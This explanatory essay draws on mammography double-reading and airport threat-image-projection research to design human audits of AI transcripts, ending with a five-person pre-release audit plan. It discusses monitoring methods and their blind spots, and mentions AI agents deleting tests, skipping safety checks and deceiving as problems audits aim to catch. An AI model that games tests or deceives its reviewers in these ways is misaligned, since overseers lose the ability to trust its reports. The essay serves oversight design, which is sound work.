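In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018) measured what an independent second reader added on 99,013 Dutch mammograms. The programme recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted to recall her.

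| | First reader | Added by second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 |
| False alarms per cancer | 3.8 | 6.5 |

Adding a second reader increased cancers found by 13% and false alarms by 23%. The second reader found one extra cancer in about 1,200 readings, compared with one in 161 for the first reader. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody else would look at the image, so the first reader's results may not show how a lone reader would perform.

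Consensus or arbitration removes many of the false alarms. According to *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, earlier research found that double reading led to more recalls than single reading when it lacked such a step, and to fewer when it included one. But readers can also talk each other out of a correct flag. The same paper cites two studies in which women whose cases a consensus meeting had dismissed later had more cancers between screenings than women whom both readers had passed. Robinson and Johnston (2024), in *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration*, describe a unit that discussed 815 disputed cases in two years, recalled 312 of the women and found 40 cancers, all of which it would have missed if it had passed every disputed case.

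The choice of rule matters as much for auditors. Suppose each reader catches 60% of problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless items, and their errors are independent. In the example queue of 1,000 items with 20 problems, they would do as follows.

| Rule | Problems caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 12 | 98 |
| Two readers, either flag counts | 17 | 186 |
| Two readers, both must flag | 7 | 10 |
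| Two readers, a third settles disagreements | 13 | 27 |

A third reader of the same ability removes most false alarms, but also nearly all of the extra detections. Real arbitrators should do better, because they know which passage worried the first reader and can check it. Even so, an organisation that wants to vouch for its items should follow up every flag from either reader.

Second readings also use time that could go to unread items. If 1% of items contain a problem, auditors would find 3.6 problems on average by reading 600 different items once, but 2.5 at best by reading 300 items twice. Someone looking for a single example of deception would therefore do better to give each reader different items. Double reading is worthwhile when missing a problem in a particular item would do serious harm.

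### Why two people miss the same problem

Two readers who each catch 60% of problems miss 40% each. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so together they catch 84%. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here m is the share that each reader misses and ρ is the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, both readers miss 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 28%, so the pair catches only 72%. With a correlation of 1, the second reader adds nothing.

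In the Dutch data, the correlation is about 0.54, assuming that both radiologists were equally good and counting every cancer that appeared before the next screening as a miss. This probably overstates the effect of the readers' shared habits, since many of those later cancers were not visible on the earlier image. If only a quarter of them were visible, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Similarly, adding readers to an audit can't help find problems that leave no trace in the text.

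Seeing the first reader's opinion may make misses overlap more. An earlier Dutch study, *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009), covered 106,093 mammograms for which the second radiologist could see the first one's decision but aimed not to look before making their own. Sensitivity rose from 63.9% with one reader to 68.6% with two, which implies a correlation of about 0.8 between the readers' misses. But these mammograms were on film and the later ones were digital, so comparing the two sets can't isolate the effect of independence. Coolen and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, which found that independent second readings detected more cancers than informed ones but also produced more false alarms.

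Giving both auditors the same AI summary could do similar damage. Suppose the summary keeps the evidence for 75% of problems, and each auditor recognises 80% of those. Each catches 60%, and together they catch 72%, which is what they would catch if their misses had a correlation of 0.5. Adding more auditors who read the same summary could never raise the total above 75%. An auditing agent's verdict, a shared list of highlighted passages or a colleague's remark could also lead both readers to miss the same problem. The radiologists in Coolen and colleagues' study read independently, but they still shared one such cue, because both could see whether the technician who took the image would have recalled the woman.

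Readers can also share blind spots without sharing any material. Two people with the same training may both recognise a deleted test but not tampering with a database. If both learned one narrow definition of "deceptive", they will pass the same borderline cases.

Duijm and colleagues' results suggest that a different kind of reader can help. Two radiographers (the technicians who take the images) also read every mammogram, and the radiologists did not know their opinions. One radiologist and the two radiographers would have caught 75.2% of cancers, compared with 68.6% for two radiologists. They would also have recalled 1.96% of women instead of 1.36%, so part of the gain came from flagging more readily. An audit team could pair a programmer with someone who studies deception, or give an AI summary to only one of the two readers. Changing the reading order seems less useful, since the English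 screening trial described earlier found almost no benefit when two readers read a batch in opposite orders.

### Planted weapons at airports

*One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, quotes Donald Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones for radar operators and factory inspectors. Airports now do this with *threat image projection*. As a screener inspects passengers' bags, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of the bag images. When the screener sees anything suspicious, they press a button and learn at once whether the item was fictional. If it was, they inspect the bag again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag.

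The system records the share of planted items that each screener detects. It usually can't measure false alarms, because screeners also stop bags for ordinary reasons, such as an oversized bottle. In the EU, screeners who score below a set threshold must get extra training.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether these scores predict the detection of real objects. They used four years of data from a European airport, covering about 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners. The airport had also run 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through security in their bags, and screeners caught 79% of these. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation better than average had nearly 1.5 times the average screener's odds of catching an item, which would mean a detection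 rate of about 85% instead of 79%.

Planted items are therefore useful for comparing screeners with each other or over time. They are less useful for estimating how many real threats get through, because screeners caught a larger share of the planted images than of the real objects. They also don't measure how well other parts of a checkpoint work. According to Good Morning America, a 2015 report found that undercover teams had got weapons or explosives past US airport security in 95% of attempts, but those attempts tested body searches and equipment as well as X-ray reading.

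Scoring one person reliably takes many planted items. On average, Buser and colleagues needed 125 per screener for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They needed 214 for a reliability of 0.8, the minimum they recommend when a score affects someone's job. The number needed rose over the four years as most screeners came to detect nearly all of the images. The screeners may have become more skilled or learned to recognize the images.

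Many of the images also look wrong. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them and judged 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. Others showed a placement no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The screeners judged 65% of images unrealistic when the weapon was among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag.

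The visible flaws probably inflate scores only slightly. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the weapons. Weapons at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but removing that flaw would have raised the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Weapons that passed through other objects were no easier to find than the rest.

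Keeping tests secret may matter more. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US government's audit office (GAO), found that when a contractor took over covert tests from local staff at 40 airports, screeners did worse at most of them. Officials suspected that the earlier tests had not stayed secret, partly because local staff had trouble finding testers whom the screeners would not recognise. GAO also found that nearly 14% of US airports had submitted no planted-image results in 2013. At some airports, new X-ray machines had been incompatible with the software, so nobody was being tested this way.

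### Planting problems in an audit queue

The airport research suggests starting with a real transcript from the ordinary queue and changing as little as possible. A deleted test in a long, untidy coding session is harder to spot than a confession in a short chat, just as a gun is harder to spot in a full suitcase than on a purse. Every part of the record has to fit the change. If the change makes the agent skip a safety check, the action log must not show the check, and the final report should describe the work as a real agent would.

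The planted problems should also vary in kind and position. Reviewers in the earlier experiments found missing steps much harder to spot than contradictions, and the same coding error much harder to find in the last file than in the first. A test made up of contradictions near the start would therefore overstate how well auditors find problems. Colleagues can test whether the edits are realistic by trying to pick out the edited transcripts from a mixed pile, without being asked to look for misconduct. If they do better than chance, the edits are noticeable. Adding some edited but harmless transcripts to the queue would show whether auditors are flagging the editing itself.

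Internal explanations are harder to fake. Someone who edits a transcript to plant deception has to run the explanation tool again, and the new activations come from a model that is reading the edited text and may never have intended the deception. A developer could instead use transcripts from a model trained to misbehave. This raises the same problem as the deception detector described earlier, which detected planted sabotage but not deception that had arisen on its own. A high score on planted items shows that auditors are reading carefully and can recognise those kinds of problem, but not that they would recognise other kinds.

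Planting items also makes problems more common, which changes how people read. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) describes an experiment in which 71 professional screeners searched images with a target prevalence of 12.5% or 50%. At the higher prevalence, they detected more of the weapons and raised more false alarms. The full effect developed over about the first 20 minutes, as screeners experienced the prevalence for themselves, and telling them the prevalence in advance was not enough to produce it.

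Planting items partly benefits an audit, since the extra problems should counteract the tendency to miss rare ones. But the measured sensitivity applies only while the planted items are there. An organisation that plants items for one week will probably overestimate what its auditors catch during the rest of the year. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted weapons may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted item. An auditor who learns that a suspicious transcript was not planted could likewise drop a correct flag.

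### Breaks, rotation, checklists and feedback

EU rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray reading at a time. Buser reports that the limit probably comes from laboratory studies of vigilance, not from research on baggage screening. In the experiment with 71 screeners, one group took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes and the other worked for an hour without stopping. Breaks made no measurable difference to detection, but the group without them reported more distress. The break schedule accounted for about 12% of the variation in distress.

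In Buser's four-month airport study, described earlier, screeners who could stop at any time within an hour worked for about 35 minutes on average. They reported no more distress than colleagues on the usual schedule. Differences between individual screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in hits, while time on task, workload, time of day and the progress of the study together accounted for 1.8%. An audit manager would probably gain more from finding out which auditors read well than from adjusting the break schedule.

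Airport screeners normally rotate between four positions, but neither of Buser's studies isolated the effect of rotation. The case for rotating auditors between tasks therefore rests on custom and common sense. Changing who works with whom has a clearer purpose, because it stops two people from settling into the same habits and lets the organisation compare how often different pairs miss the same planted items.

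A short checklist could direct reviewers' attention to errors they tend to overlook. Reviewers could use it to check whether the log contains any action the explanation omits, and whether the end of the transcript is consistent with the instructions at the start, though a completed checklist would not prove that they had read carefully. This suggestion is based on error patterns in earlier experiments rather than a trial of checklists, so an organisation should test the checklist on planted items before requiring it.

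Feedback has better support, though its effects are mixed. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants fixed nearly twice the share of hidden errors after seeing how their first programs did, though practice may explain part of the gain. But regular feedback can make people less willing to flag rare problems. Telling auditors which planted problems they missed should carry less of this risk than confirming every item they correctly passed.

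None of these measures will help much if reviewers have no time to read. Tate and Yang, in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, draw on an industry panel where participants described staff generating a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and leaving an expert to spend hours correcting it. They argue that organisations have to budget for review. A panel discussion can't show how common the problem is, but the reading times in earlier sections support the same conclusion.

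### What Article 14 will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

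Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate.

This is the "both must flag" rule from the table above. It protects people from false matches but does not reduce missed ones, so an audit that copied it would catch fewer problems than a single reader would. The article also doesn't set a minimum detection rate or a test of whether two people's errors are independent. Two officers who read the same persuasive AI summary could both confirm a false match.

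These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July. That law postpones sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including biometric identification and hiring. For AI in regulated products, it is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Reading a general-purpose model's transcripts before release is not a listed high-risk use, so most of the audits discussed here would fall outside Article 14 even after these dates.

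### An audit plan for five people

Suppose a company gives a five-person team two weeks to audit a model before release. Four are auditors. The fifth, the audit lead, prepares the planted items beforehand, keeps the answer key and follows up on flags. The thresholds below are judgements that another organisation could set differently.

Each auditor reads for five hours a day over ten working days, giving the team 200 hours in total. At 20 minutes per item, enough to read a 5,000-token transcript and record a decision, the team can complete 600 readings.

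| | Items | Readers per item | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from high-risk work | 160 | 2 | 320 |
| Random sample of other transcripts | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Planted problems | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Edited but harmless transcripts | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 400 | | 600 |

The team reads 200 items twice and 200 once, in a random order that differs between auditors, and nobody knows which items have a second reader. The four auditors form six pairs. They take breaks when they like, record a first decision before seeing any AI verdict, and don't discuss an item until both readers have finished it. They learn about any planted problem only then, so one reader can't warn the other.

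A flag from either reader triggers a follow-up. If auditors wrongly flag 10% of harmless items independently of each other, the audit lead will have about 50 false alarms to check, which will take about 25 hours at half an hour each. The lead records the reason for dismissing any flag, and the auditor who raised it can attach a dissent to the final report.

Planted problems make up 10% of each auditor's queue, well above the 1% to 4% that airports use, so the measured sensitivity is likely to be somewhat too high. At 3%, however, the team would see only nine planted problems, too few to measure sensitivity. Even at 10%, each auditor sees only 15, so the results can be used to judge the team but not its individual members.

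If the pairs catch fewer than 21 of the 30 planted problems (70%), the audit is void and the company can't cite it as evidence of safety, although any real problems it found still count. A team whose pairs catch half of such problems on average would pass only about 2% of the time, and one whose pairs catch 84% would pass 98% of the time. Pairs that catch 72% would fail about a third of the time, because 30 items are too few to measure the catch rate precisely. The company should report every attempt, because a poor team that can keep repeating the audit will eventually pass.

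Passing would still support only a modest claim. If the team finds no real problems in the 160 high-risk transcripts and its pairs catch 70% of problems, the corrected rule of three gives an upper bound of about 2.7% on the prevalence of problems in high-risk transcripts. Ruling out rarer problems would take a larger sample.

An outside evaluator should write at least ten of the planted items, because the audit lead could make the test too easy without meaning to. If auditors catch nearly all of the lead's items but few of the outside evaluator's, the lead's items were probably too obvious.

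The audit lead may halt the release without anyone else's approval if the team has confirmed a serious problem or the audit is void. The lead reports to the board, not to the managers responsible for the product. Only the board can lift the halt, and it has to give its reasons in writing.
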